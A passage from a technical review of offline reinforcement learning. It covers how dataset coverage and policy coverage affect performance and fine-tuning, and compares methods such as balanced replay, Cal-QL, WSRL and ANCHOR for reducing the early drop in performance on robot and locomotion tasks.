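Bootstrapping explains the difference. DQN's target uses the highest value in the next state, so overestimating one unrecorded action beside the best route can distort the values along that route. In these nearly deterministic environments, a single recorded example is enough to show what the action does. CQL doesn't need the example because it lowers the unrecorded action's value anyway. Coverage and pessimism can both prevent this error, but only coverage can show that an unfamiliar action is good.

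Even when the data included every state-action pair, DQN and CQL both did worse as the data moved further from what the best policy would do. Santos and colleagues suggest that such data make it harder for values to spread back from the rewards. A pair that appears once in a large dataset counts as covered, but training seldom uses it.

The proportions matter as well, because a value function that generalises has to share its capacity between states. Santos and colleagues built a four-state problem in which the agent could only represent one action's value as 1.25 times another's, although the true values were about −35 and 100. When the two actions appeared about equally often in the data, the agent's compromise between the two values led it to choose correctly in both decision states. When the more valuable action made up over 65% of their combined appearances, the agent chose wrongly in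 both states, even though the dataset still covered both actions.

### More of the same data

Sujit and colleagues tested how much of a dataset an algorithm needs. They started each agent with 5,000 transitions and added one more at every training update. On the D4RL locomotion data, learning stagnated after the agents had received 20–30% of the dataset. With half the data, most algorithms reached about 90% of their final performance. Too little training did not explain the stagnation, because doubling the number of updates per transition left performance about the same or made it worse.

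The researchers offer two interpretations: the algorithms may be efficient, or the datasets may lack diversity. The experiment's design favours the second, because each dataset was shuffled and its first fifth was therefore already a random sample of the whole. If a certain kind of stumble accounts for one transition in 10,000, the first 200,000 transitions would contain about 20 examples and the remaining 800,000 about 80 more. The extra data would still contain no examples of a situation the recording policy never reached.

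In another test, Sujit and colleagues supplied random, then medium, then expert data. Most algorithms improved when the source changed, though few did so on all three robots. New kinds of data could restart learning, but quality and coverage changed together, so the test does not separate their effects.

More recent evidence also suggests that dataset size alone is a poor predictor of performance. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* describes a model that predicts how well ten algorithms will do on a dataset. The most informative features were the source of the recordings, such as a human or a trained agent, and the average episode length. Dataset size added relatively little. The model had no measure of coverage, so these results don't show how much coverage would have improved its predictions.

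### Where a trained agent chooses badly

When an offline agent performs poorly, researchers usually suspect the critic. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They used algorithms that finish training the critic before they train the policy, so they could give the two parts different amounts of data. The bottleneck is whichever part improves performance more when it gets extra data. They did 15,488 training runs in eight environments, with three ways of training a critic and three ways of deriving a policy from it.

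The method used to train the policy from the critic often mattered more than the method used to train the critic. IQL usually trains its policy by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which is imitation weighted by the critic's ratings. An alternative, DDPG+BC, which trains the policy much as TD3+BC does, was about as good as AWR or better in 15 of 16 comparisons. With IQL critics and exploratory recordings of a walking robot, DDPG+BC scored 191 on average and AWR scored 99. One reason is that a few highly rated transitions can dominate AWR's training, so it makes poor use of much of the data. The main exception was a large AntMaze task with sparse rewards, where learning the values was harder than training the policy from them.

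Park and colleagues then measured the squared distance between the agent's action and an expert's in three sets of states: those in the training recordings, those in recordings held out from training, and those the agent visited during its own runs. They tracked these errors while fine-tuning IQL on six D4RL tasks. In many tasks, the errors on both sets of recordings stayed flat as the agent improved, and only the error in the states it visited fell. That error was also the best predictor of performance.

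Park and colleagues conclude that agents trained offline may already choose actions about as well as they can in familiar states, and that they often fail by choosing badly in states they meet only at test time. The measurements fit this conclusion but don't fully establish it. The error in visited states can fall because the agent chooses better in them or because it has started visiting easier ones. The measure also penalises good actions that differ from the expert's, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

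Another experiment also supports this conclusion. During test runs, the researchers nudged each of the policy's actions in the direction that raised the critic's value, without further training of the critic or the policy. This improved performance on many tasks. The critic therefore held useful information about the states the agent was visiting, and the policy had not learned to use it.

If unfamiliar states are the problem, data that covers more states should help even when the recorded actions are worse. Park and colleagues tested this on AntMaze and the pen-turning hand by recording expert policies with different amounts of action noise. Performance generally improved as the noise took the expert into more states. They advise prioritising coverage over optimality when collecting data, especially around the states an optimal policy is likely to visit.

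The noisy expert still knew how to do the task, so its recordings stayed near good routes and included recoveries from small errors. This is good evidence for adding noise to an expert's actions, but not for replacing the expert with an agent that doesn't know the task.

### Data collected without a task

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, collected data with agents that had no task. In their approach, ExORL, an agent first explores without any external reward, for example by seeking transitions it cannot yet predict. The researchers then choose a task and calculate the reward each recorded transition would have earned in it. Finally, they train a new agent offline on the relabelled data.

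Yarats and colleagues compared nine ways of exploring and five learning algorithms on simulated bodies. Plain TD3, which has no safeguard against actions missing from the data, usually beat TD3+BC, CQL and another offline algorithm. On D4RL, TD3 had needed the behaviour-cloning term that TD3+BC adds. They suggest that the critic has to extrapolate less when the data are diverse. When the data came from an agent trained on a specific task, TD3+BC was the strongest of the three algorithms they tested on that data.

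Researchers compared two kinds of data by recording one agent learning to make a walking robot stand and another exploring freely. They then used each dataset to train TD3 to stand, walk, run and flip. Average performance was 106% higher with the exploratory data. But the other dataset was collected only for standing, so this result mainly reflects how well the data transfer to new tasks.

Dataset size also mattered more than in the D4RL tests. Performance kept improving as Yarats and colleagues increased the exploratory data from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, although the gains on the running task had begun to level off by the end. Collecting more data adds more variety when the explorer keeps looking for new situations than when a fixed policy mostly repeats the same behaviour.

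Exploration methods sometimes collected data from the wrong states. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, random actions gave better data than any of the exploration methods. The exploration methods pushed the arm outside its workspace, where there was little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position. In HalfCheetah's running task, agents trained on exploratory data performed much worse than the best policy, probably because the exploration methods seldom reached states with high rewards.

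### When broad data beat expert data

Factory scheduling provides the clearest recent case for training on mediocre data. The agent assigns operations to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a variant of CQL on schedules from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm (which improves solutions by combining and altering them) and random choices. The random schedules were 28% longer than the best known, and the genetic algorithm's were 7% longer, but the agent trained on random schedules performed better. Its schedules were 10.7% longer than the best known, compared with 13.1% for the agent trained on the genetic algorithm's schedules.

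The random dataset had half as many schedules per problem as the genetic algorithm's dataset, but 2.6 times as many different state-action pairs. Across the datasets, state-action coverage (SACo) was strongly correlated with performance, and trajectory quality (TQ) was not. The agent trained on the random dataset had only a modest advantage, since results with the genetic algorithm's data varied by about two points between runs. Neither agent matched the genetic algorithm without generating 100 schedules and keeping the best.

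Random data suits scheduling for two reasons. Every schedule has the same number of steps, so a random scheduler reaches the late stages as reliably as a good one. Each decision also earns an immediate reward that reflects how much it lengthened the schedule, so the good decisions can be identified even in a poor schedule.

Van Remmerden and colleagues removed each feature in turn. When recordings had a 10% chance of ending at every step, the agent trained on random data finished 39% above the best known solutions, compared with 27% for the agent trained on dispatching rules. When the reward came only at the end, the agent trained on the genetic algorithm's data did slightly better than the agent trained on random data, finishing 12.9% above the best known solutions compared with 13.7%. Hopper's random recordings also end early, because a fall ends the episode before the robot reaches the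 states it needs to learn about.

The effect of coverage also depends on the learning algorithm. In the original scheduling task, cloning finished 14% above the best known solutions when trained on the genetic algorithm's data and 22% above when trained on random data. IQL didn't benefit from random data either, probably because its critic never has to evaluate unrecorded actions. Older comparisons may also have undervalued cloning, and therefore narrow expert data. *JumpStart* found that cloning often ranked near the bottom in earlier work but moved closer to the middle in continuous-control tasks once the researchers had tuned every algorithm.

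Broad but mediocre data are therefore most likely to outperform expert data when they include the states a good policy needs, the rewards distinguish good decisions from bad ones, and the algorithm learns values that its policy can use. Expert data are the safer choice for cloning and for tasks where early mistakes end the episode or poor behaviour almost never finds a reward. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies very large groups of interacting agents, similarly found that coverage predicted performance better than quality did, except at the extremes of expert and fully random data.

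Someone who can decide what to record may not have to choose between task-specific and exploratory recordings. When Yarats and colleagues mixed the two kinds without changing the total size, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. On the original task, a fairly small share of exploratory data was enough for TD3 to match TD3+BC trained only on the task-specific recordings.

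## How does coverage affect fine-tuning?

Broad recordings help an agent improve online only if its policy still produces the behaviour they contain. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 recordings of a robot arm lifting a mug, 950 by the handle and 50 by the rim. A policy trained on it might try the rim in 5% of attempts at first, in 0.5% after longer training, and never after fine-tuning on mugs whose handles face the arm. If the next mug has its handle against a wall, the arm needs the rim grip, which the policy no longer tries even though the dataset still contains 50 examples of it.

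Policy coverage is the range of useful behaviour that a policy still produces with reasonable probability. Ni and colleagues distinguish it from dataset coverage and warn that it may shrink further during fine-tuning. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, the agents that kept cloning lost variety in this way, while frozen policies trained on low-quality data kept enough useful actions to improve. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that fine-tuning should preserve the dataset or the pre-trained policy, whichever is stronger. Their predictions matched the results in 45 of 63 cases.

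### Varied recordings and the initial drop

Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents pre-trained on D4RL's medium and medium-replay datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. They trained each agent offline with TD3+BC for 500,000 updates, then fine-tuned it online for 200,000 steps with either TD3+BC or plain TD3, which has no behaviour-cloning term. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

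With plain TD3, performance often collapsed as soon as fine-tuning began. The collapse was more noticeable after pre-training on medium data, and those agents had more trouble recovering their earlier performance. TD3+BC stayed stable but usually improved more slowly. Luo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a critic that overestimates the value of new states, and they expect its errors to be milder after pre-training on varied data. They recommend pre-training the critic on both good and bad actions.

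They describe the two groups' offline performance as comparable, but their scores for the agents fine-tuned with TD3 show that it was not comparable for some bodies.

| Body | Medium-replay: before → after | Medium: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 78 → 128 | 113 → 123 |
| HalfCheetah | 44 → 70 | 47 → 70 |
| Hopper | 46 → 103 | 55 → 89 |
| Walker2d | 73 → 100 | 81 → 82 |

The medium agents started higher on all four bodies, and by 35 points on Ant, so they could lose more points and had a higher score to regain. A low start can hide a drop, as it did on the door task that Cho and colleagues used. But a lower start cannot explain why the medium-replay agents matched the medium agents' final score on HalfCheetah and beat it on the other three bodies.

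The datasets also differ in quality and size. The recordings shared a pool with the new experience, so a larger dataset also diluted the new experience more.

Two further tests make this explanation less likely. TD3 still collapsed when Luo and colleagues fixed the proportion of old and new data. When they left out the old data altogether, TD3 still collapsed after pre-training on the medium dataset but was generally more stable after pre-training on medium-replay. The exception was Walker2d, where the medium-replay agent also collapsed without the old data.

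The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that something about medium-replay data protects an agent, but it does not show that variety is the cause. Nobody measured the datasets' coverage, and the protection could come specifically from the early failures that medium-replay data contains. Lee and colleagues' comparison of random and medium-expert data also suggests that variety helps, but those datasets differ greatly in quality too.

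A more controlled comparison comes from robot policies that learn by imitation. In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) generated two sets of recordings for the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks. They made one set with ordinary RL, which tended to settle on a single way of doing each task. For the other, they sorted human demonstrations into three patterns of behaviour, then used RL to improve each pattern separately. When fitting a book into an upright holder, for example, the robot learned to turn the book clockwise or anticlockwise.

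Two large robot policies, π0 and OpenVLA, were each pre-trained separately on the varied data and the ordinary data, with roughly equal amounts of data and the same number of training steps. The policies were then fine-tuned briefly on human demonstrations of tasks from four other LIBERO suites. π0's average success rate was 16.5% with the varied data and 13.5% with the ordinary data, and OpenVLA's was 16.7% and 9.4%.

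This is better evidence that variety itself helps, because dataset size and training time are unlikely to explain the difference. But the gains were uneven. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 19% to 34% on tasks with new goals but only from 3.0% to 3.7% on tasks with new objects. The two ways of generating data may also produce recordings that differ in more than variety. Since the fine-tuning was supervised, with no trial and error, the experiment provides no evidence about the initial drop.

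### Counting the situations a policy can still solve

A policy's average success rate can rise while its coverage falls. Suppose one policy succeeds 50% of the time from each of two starting positions, and another succeeds 100% of the time from the first but only 10% from the second. The second policy has the higher average, 55% compared with 50%.

If each policy gets eight attempts from each position, the first succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or about 0.996, from either position. The second is certain to succeed from the easy position, but its probability of succeeding at least once from the hard one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57, so its average across the two positions is about 0.785.

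These averages are the two policies' pass@8. In general, if a policy succeeds from starting condition c with probability q(c), then

pass@k = average over c of [1 − (1 − q(c))ᵏ]

Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measure reliability with pass@1, the ordinary success rate, and coverage with pass@k for a large k. They intend pass@k for simulators, which can return to exactly the same start, and don't suggest that a deployed robot should get repeated attempts. Pass@k measures coverage only narrowly, because a policy that knows only one grip has a perfect pass@k if that grip works from every start.

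Sun and colleagues tracked pass@k during the training of two kinds of robot policy. They trained diffusion policies from camera images on five simulated tasks from the MimicGen collection, with 200 demonstrations per task. They also trained π0.5, a large robot policy already trained on other data, on 65 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, with 100 demonstrations per task. They saved copies of each network, known as checkpoints, during training.

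Pass@k peaked earlier for larger values of k. Average success could keep improving or hold steady while pass@k for large k fell. On a threading task, the researchers ran every checkpoint 32 times from each of 500 starting conditions. The number of conditions with no successes fell at first. Later it rose again, along with the number where the policy nearly always succeeded. Training had made the policy more reliable where it was already good and worse where it was weak.

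### Why coverage shrinks when the data stay the same

Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, in which a network learns the particular examples in its training set at the expense of what they have in common. They split 1,000 threading demonstrations into two training sets of 200 and a test set of 600, and trained a policy on each training set. On the test set, the two policies' actions first became more alike and then diverged, while each policy's actions moved closer to those in its own training set.

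The damage occurred mainly in the last few steps of the process by which a diffusion policy turns noise into an action. Late checkpoints did better than early ones on the training demonstrations at every noise level, but worse on unseen demonstrations when little noise remained. Performance generally worsened more in situations with few similar demonstrations.

One experiment tested whether this affected the robot's success by using the epoch-800 network for the first eight of its ten steps and the epoch-200 network for the last two (an epoch is one pass through the training data). This restored most of the earlier network's advantage in pass@10 and lowered pass@1. Using the earlier network for any other pair of steps had little effect.

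The same decline appeared in networks with 24 million to 1 billion parameters, under several learning-rate schedules, and in policies that received the exact state instead of images. With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 200, the decline was generally weaker and in several cases came later. More data can therefore help preserve policy coverage, but two dataset sizes are too few to show how much is enough.

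### Choosing a checkpoint without running the robot

Measuring pass@k takes thousands of attempts from identical starts, which is impractical on a real robot. Sun and colleagues propose a rule that needs only demonstrations held out from training. At each recorded moment, the policy generates many actions, and the rule ranks them by their squared distance from the demonstrator's action. The smallest distances indicate whether the policy can still produce a good action, and the largest indicate how far off its bad ones are. During training, the smallest distances reach their minimum early and then grow, while the largest keep shrinking for longer.

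The rule takes the error at each percentile, averages it over the recorded moments, and rescales it across all checkpoints:

score = (log error − lowest log error) / (highest log error − lowest log error)

At each percentile, the best checkpoint scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The average score over the percentiles below the median measures coverage, and the average over those above it measures reliability. The rule picks the checkpoint for which the larger of these two averages is smallest. If three checkpoints have coverage and reliability scores of (0.1, 0.8), (0.3, 0.25) and (0.9, 0.05), their larger scores are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, so the rule picks the second.

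On the threading task, the rule selected epoch 350 out of 800. A similar balancing rule applied to the measured pass@k values selected the same checkpoint, and on other tasks the two selections were close. Picking the checkpoint with the smallest best-of-k error works less well because it favours very early policies that produce a few excellent actions among many poor ones, while a robot has to act well throughout an attempt.

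A real robot showed a similar pattern when pushing a T-shaped block using only wrist cameras. Sun and colleagues trained a policy on 680 human demonstrations and tested two checkpoints five times from each of 20 starts. The checkpoint chosen by the rule, from epoch 46, beat the final one, from epoch 200, by 10% on pass@1 and 20% on pass@5. They did not fine-tune either checkpoint on this task.

### Fine-tuning from the broader policy

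The simulation experiments compared the chosen checkpoint with the final one from the same training run. Both had learned from the same demonstrations and had similar pass@1, but the chosen checkpoint had substantially higher pass@k at large k.

In the first test, filtered cloning, each policy made the same number of attempts. The researchers added the successful attempts to the original demonstrations and trained a new policy on the combined data. The earlier example suggests why coverage should help. With 50 attempts from each position, the first policy would on average succeed 25 times from each, while the second would succeed 50 times from the easy position and 5 times from the hard one. The second policy would provide more successes in total but far fewer from the hard position, where the robot needs practice.

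The second test measured how well a critic learns from each policy's attempts, including the failures. The critic had to rank eight possible action sequences at moments it had not seen. Its score was how often it put a pair of sequences in the right order, based on estimates of their true values made by continuing the simulation 16 times from each sequence.

| Test | Chosen checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
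|---|---|---|
| Filtered cloning, threading: pass@1 / pass@32 | 0.371 / 0.886 | 0.321 / 0.812 |
| Filtered cloning, mug clean-up: pass@1 / pass@32 | 0.558 / 0.914 | 0.502 / 0.866 |
| Critic's ranking accuracy, threading | 0.534 | 0.521 |
| Critic's ranking accuracy, mug clean-up | 0.589 | 0.547 |

The gains from filtered cloning are modest but consistent. The gains in ranking are smaller, and random guessing would rank half the pairs correctly, so neither critic was much use on the threading task.

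The other tests fine-tuned the policies themselves. In residual RL, the pre-trained policy stays frozen and a second network learns corrections to its actions. Starting from the chosen checkpoint gave better results than starting from the final one on all five MimicGen tasks, with both 200 and 500 demonstrations. When Sun and colleagues used OGPO, which updates the whole policy, the chosen checkpoint was better on four of the five tasks. It was also better after supervised fine-tuning on RoboCasa, in both pass@1 and pass@32.

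A higher pass@k does not always make a checkpoint a better starting point. Sun and colleagues also tried much earlier checkpoints with more coverage but a lower success rate. These could do worse early in residual RL because they failed more often, but on some tasks they eventually overtook the chosen checkpoint. Which checkpoint did better depended on the task and on how much online experience the agent could collect. The researchers conclude that large-k pass@k is a useful predictor among checkpoints with similar pass@1, but cannot rank all checkpoints for every method.

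The chosen checkpoint differs from others with similar pass@1 in coverage, but it has also had less training. A less trained network might be easier to change, which could explain some of the gain under OGPO or supervised fine-tuning. This cannot explain the gain in residual RL, where the policy is frozen, or in filtered cloning, where a new policy learns from the attempts. Those results are better evidence for coverage, though an overfitted policy may also act differently in ways that pass@k does not measure.

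### Broadening a policy on purpose

A stronger test would change policy coverage directly while keeping the demonstrations and the initial success rate the same. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It starts from a weakness of ordinary cloning, which gives no probability to an action that never appears in the demonstrations for a familiar state, even if the demonstrator sometimes takes it.

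Suppose the demonstrations pass through a state ten times, and the demonstrator takes action A seven times, action B three times, and actions C and D never. Cloning gives the four actions probabilities of 70%, 30%, 0% and 0%. But ten visits are too few to be sure that the demonstrator never takes C or D. If every way of behaving was equally plausible beforehand, the expected probability of an action is

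(times taken + 1) / (visits to the state + number of actions)

This gives 57%, 29%, 7% and 7%. After 1,000 visits, an action that still hadn't appeared would get only about 0.1%, so the policy stays broad only where there is little data.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the gap left by cloning can prevent further attempts by the cloned policy from revealing a near-optimal policy. In one pair of environments, cloning from too few demonstrations misses a necessary action at least half the time, and the cloned policy then never tries it. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere fixes this but also spoils behaviour that was already right. A suitable mixture of cloning and the formula above keeps cloning's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and still gives the demonstrator's actions a reasonable chance of being tried.

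For robots, whose actions are continuous, the method trains a group of networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the recorded actions, with more noise where the networks disagree, and trains the policy on these noisy actions.

The tests of PostBC covered three Robomimic tasks and 16 LIBERO tasks, all with simulated robot arms. In one form of fine-tuning, the pre-trained policy made 2,000 attempts and a critic was trained on them. The policy then proposed several actions at a time, and the robot took the one the critic valued most highly. The table gives success rates in per cent.

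| Tasks | Cloning, before | PostBC, before | Cloning, after | PostBC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1 | 44.7 | 76.9 | 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9 | 18.1 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
| LIBERO, average of 16 tasks | 22.2 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 63.4 |

Because the policies performed almost equally well before fine-tuning, learned from the same demonstrations and went through the same fine-tuning, this result is the best causal evidence here that a broader policy can improve more. Adding equal noise in every state gave 47.6% on LIBERO, so both the amount of variety and where it appears seem to matter. Two gradual RL methods also benefited from starting with the PostBC policy, needing about half as many samples to reach 75% success on some Robomimic tasks.

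On a real robot arm, with only ten demonstrations, fine-tuning raised the cloned policy from 3 to 5 successes in 20 attempts at putting toy corn in a pot, and the PostBC policy from 7 to 13. These numbers are small, and the PostBC policy started with a higher success rate.

Broader coverage could give the critic more informative attempts to learn from or better actions to choose from. Wagenmaker and colleagues separated these effects on the Lift task by using one policy to collect the attempts and another to propose actions afterwards. When the cloned policy collected the data and the PostBC policy proposed the actions, the success rate was 82.7%, about the same as when PostBC did both. With the roles reversed, it was only 29.4%, so the benefit on this task came from the wider choice of actions. The filtered-cloning results suggest that varied attempts can also help, so whether they do probably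 depends on how the agent learns from them.

Neither group measured the initial drop. Their experiments compare how quickly agents improve and how well they perform after fine-tuning. An agent with a broad policy could still get worse at the start of fine-tuning if its critic is wrong. The evidence that coverage reduces the drop comes mainly from comparisons between datasets, where quality and other differences are harder to rule out as explanations.

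Broadening a policy can also hurt its performance. When Sun and colleagues tested PostBC on MimicGen, it preserved pass@10 better than ordinary training but lowered pass@1 on some tasks. They suggest the added noise can turn a recorded action into one that no longer suits the scene. They also used twice the noise strength that Wagenmaker and colleagues found to work well in general, which may explain some of the drop.

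The paper's alternative trains a second network to generate new pairs of observations and matching actions, which make up half of each training batch. This kept pass@10 high without lowering pass@1. On a difficult assembly task with 500 demonstrations, pass@10 reached about 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 for ordinary training. Residual RL then raised the success rate above 80%, while agents that started from the ordinary policy stayed near zero. But pass@1 had also risen substantially before fine-tuning, so broader coverage may not explain all of the improvement.

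## Which methods reduce the drop, and what do they cost?

By the time fine-tuning begins, it is usually too late to collect better data or train a broader policy. Engineers can still reduce the drop by having the agent keep training on the offline data, limiting how pessimistic its critic becomes, or having the agent rely on its old policy for a while. Most of these methods protect early performance by limiting how much the agent changes, so they can also limit improvement.

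### Keeping the recordings

An agent that draws old and new transitions from one large pool rarely trains on its new experience, while one that uses only new experience may collapse. Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called balanced replay, which favours recorded transitions that resemble the agent's current behaviour. It draws each transition with a probability proportional to

w(s, a) = share of (s, a) in the new experience / share of (s, a) in the recordings

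Suppose two state-action pairs each make up 0.1% of the recordings. One makes up 0.2% of the new experience, so its ratio is 2, and the other makes up 0.01%, so its ratio is 0.1. The agent therefore trains on a transition with the first pair 20 times as often as on one with the second. Exact joint angles almost never recur, so nobody can count these shares directly. Instead, a separate neural network estimates the ratio from samples of the new experience and the recordings.

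The mix then adjusts to the data. On a two-legged walker, agents pre-trained on random behaviour soon stopped using the recordings, because their movement was no longer random. Agents pre-trained on medium-expert data kept using their recordings throughout fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues combine balanced replay with a pessimistic ensemble. They pre-train five CQL agents separately, average their critics, and merge their policies into one Gaussian policy. If one critic assigns an unfamiliar action a value of 11 and the other four assign it 2, the average is 3.8, so a single overestimate does less harm. Fine-tuning then uses SAC without CQL's penalty, and the pessimism fades as new data arrive.

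In most of the locomotion tasks, this combination learned faster and reached higher final performance than plain SAC fine-tuning and two methods that keep the restraint they used in offline training. In a test on the walker's random dataset, improvement was slow and unstable without balanced replay, even with the ensemble. Performance in that test also rose as the ensemble grew from one agent to two and then five. On three robot-arm tasks with camera images, the method learned consistently within 40,000 to 80,000 steps.

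The agent has to keep the whole dataset and train an extra network. An ensemble of five also takes up to five times as much computation, unless the networks run in parallel.

RLPD (Ball and colleagues, 2023) keeps the recordings but uses no pre-training. The actor and critic start with random weights, and half of every training batch comes from the recordings and half from new experience. It applies no pessimistic penalty. To keep the critic stable, RLPD uses an ensemble of critics and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network.

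An RLPD agent has no pre-trained skill to lose, so it has no initial drop in the usual sense. But at first it acts at random, which may be worse than any drop for someone who needs a working robot from the start.

Skipping pre-training can still be the faster way to a good final policy. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, the paper that introduced WSRL, found that RLPD learned faster than a pre-trained Cal-QL agent in three environments, although both used the recordings. But when Nakamoto and colleagues gave Cal-QL the same kind of critic as RLPD and let both make 20 updates per step, Cal-QL generally matched or exceeded RLPD's final performance and lost less reward during training. Part of RLPD's advantage over pre-trained agents may therefore come from its better online training.

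### Limiting the critic's pessimism

Cal-QL changes one term in CQL's penalty, which becomes

average of max(Q(s, a), V(s)) over the policy's actions − average Q of the dataset's actions

where V(s) is the value of the recorded behaviour in that state. The simplest estimate of V(s) is the return that followed the state in the recording. Suppose V(s) is 6. The penalty pushes down an action valued at 7, but once its value falls below 6, the maximum is 6 whatever the critic outputs, and the push stops.

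Nakamoto and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks from AntMaze, Kitchen, Adroit and a camera-based robot task. All the pre-trained agents still used the offline data during fine-tuning. Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90, CQL's from 42 to 71 and IQL's from 50 to 69. Average regret, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is the worst, was 0.22 for Cal-QL, 0.38 for IQL and 0.41 for CQL, so Cal-QL also lost the least reward during learning.

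Another agent in the comparison kept the offline data but switched from CQL to SAC when fine-tuning began. Its average score fell from 42 to 29, and its score on kitchen-partial fell from 71 to zero. Keeping the data does not by itself make it safe to remove the pessimism, although Lee and colleagues used balanced replay and an ensemble to do so on locomotion tasks.

The limit matters most when the data are narrow. In a medium-sized AntMaze, Nakamoto and colleagues recorded a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. After training on these recordings, CQL's values were much too low. Its performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning and never recovered, while Cal-QL had no drop. With a diverse dataset from a maze of the same size, CQL's values seldom fell below the limit, and the two methods performed about equally well.

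Their theory fits this result. For an idealised version of Cal-QL, they prove a bound on regret that is the smaller of two quantities. One depends on concentrability, much like the bound for Hy-Q. The other is

number of episodes × (value of the best policy − value of the recorded policy) + a learning cost

Suppose the best policy always succeeds. Over 1,000 episodes, the first term is 50 if the recorded policy succeeds 95% of the time. If the recorded policy succeeds only 10% of the time, the term is 900, and the other bound will probably be smaller. A bound based on good recordings therefore gives a stronger guarantee.

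Cal-QL adds almost no computation to CQL, but it requires the returns that the recorded behaviour achieved from each state. In Kitchen, a neural network trained to predict these returns worked about as well as the recorded returns themselves. The larger drawback is that the agent has to keep the dataset, since Cal-QL lost most of its initial success when Cho and colleagues removed it.

### Letting the old policy act first

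WSRL discards the recordings and keeps the pre-trained policy and critic. After the 5,000-step warm-up with the frozen policy, the agent trains both networks with SAC, without a pessimistic penalty. It updates the critic four times per step and, like RLPD, uses ten critics and layer normalisation.

When no method kept the offline data, WSRL clearly beat the others overall on seven tasks from AntMaze, Kitchen and Adroit. It also learned at least as fast as methods that did keep the data. Giving WSRL the whole offline dataset didn't help on average and slowed it slightly later on.

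The researchers also replaced the warm-up with 5,000 random transitions from the dataset. This worked about as well in Adroit, slightly less well in Kitchen and much less well in AntMaze, where many of the recorded transitions were probably not very relevant to reaching the goal. A warm-up of only 1,000 steps sometimes made learning unstable, and 20,000 steps slowed it on kitchen-mixed.

WSRL also worked on a real robot arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame. The pre-trained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of fine-tuning, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. A robot-learning system based on RLPD had the same recordings but no pre-training, and it failed in all 20 attempts after 50 minutes. The test measured success only before and after fine-tuning, so the arm may have got worse for a while during the seven minutes of learning after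 the warm-up.

Jump Start RL hands over control more gradually. In the version tested in the WSRL paper, the frozen policy initially starts half the episodes and acts for about 100 steps on average before the learning policy takes over. This share falls to zero over the first 100,000 steps. This version matched WSRL on Adroit but did much worse on AntMaze and Kitchen, perhaps because it did not use the pre-trained critic.

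A fixed timetable like this does not adjust to the new policy's performance. Wang, White and White's fine-tuning method builds on Jump Start but uses online performance estimates to set how much the agent may explore. In their experiments, this reduced the early drop in performance and still allowed fast learning. The method needs enough episodes to estimate performance reliably, so it has to hand over to the new policy slowly when results vary widely between episodes.

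### Holding the policy in place for a while

ANCHOR lets the policy learn from the start but penalises it for moving away from its pre-trained version. The actor maximises

average Q of its actions − β × average divergence from the pre-trained policy

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. The weight β falls in a straight line from its initial value, β₀, to zero after T steps:

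β = β₀ × max(1 − t/T, 0)

Cho and colleagues show what this does in a single state. If the policy could take any form, the best policy would give each action a probability proportional to

its pre-trained probability × exp(Q/β)

Suppose the old policy has two actions and takes the bad one 1% of the time, but the critic wrongly values it one point above the good one. The new policy takes the bad action 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and 60% of the time with β = 0.2. A strong penalty therefore allows time for the critic's error to be corrected before the policy acts on it. But the policy is also slower to adopt a rare action that really is better, so the penalty has to fade.

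The critic keeps a small part of CQL's penalty in Kitchen and none in the other main tasks. The table compares ANCHOR with Cho and colleagues' own runs of WSRL. Each cell gives the success rate at the start, the drop within 100,000 steps and the success rate at step 400,000, all in percentage points.

| Task | WSRL | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large-diverse | 24 / 7 / 68 | 33 / 10 / 97 |
| antmaze-large-play | 29 / 20 / 95 | 29 / 11 / 96 |
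| kitchen-partial | 73 / 68 / 93 | 70 / 6 / 100 |
| kitchen-mixed | 47 / 42 / 72 | 47 / 3 / 81 |
| door | 31 / 31 / 80 | 26 / 26 / 100 |
| pen | 66 / 52 / 97 | 69 / 14 / 100 |

ANCHOR's advantage is largest in Kitchen and on the pen task, where the pre-trained policy was already fairly good. On the door task, both ANCHOR and WSRL lost all their initial success. When Cho and colleagues varied the quality of the starting policy on two tasks, the penalty reduced the drop much more clearly for good starting policies than for poor ones.

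A penalty that never faded kept early performance stable but limited the final result on antmaze-large-play and kitchen-mixed. With no penalty, performance dropped sharply on all three tasks in this test.

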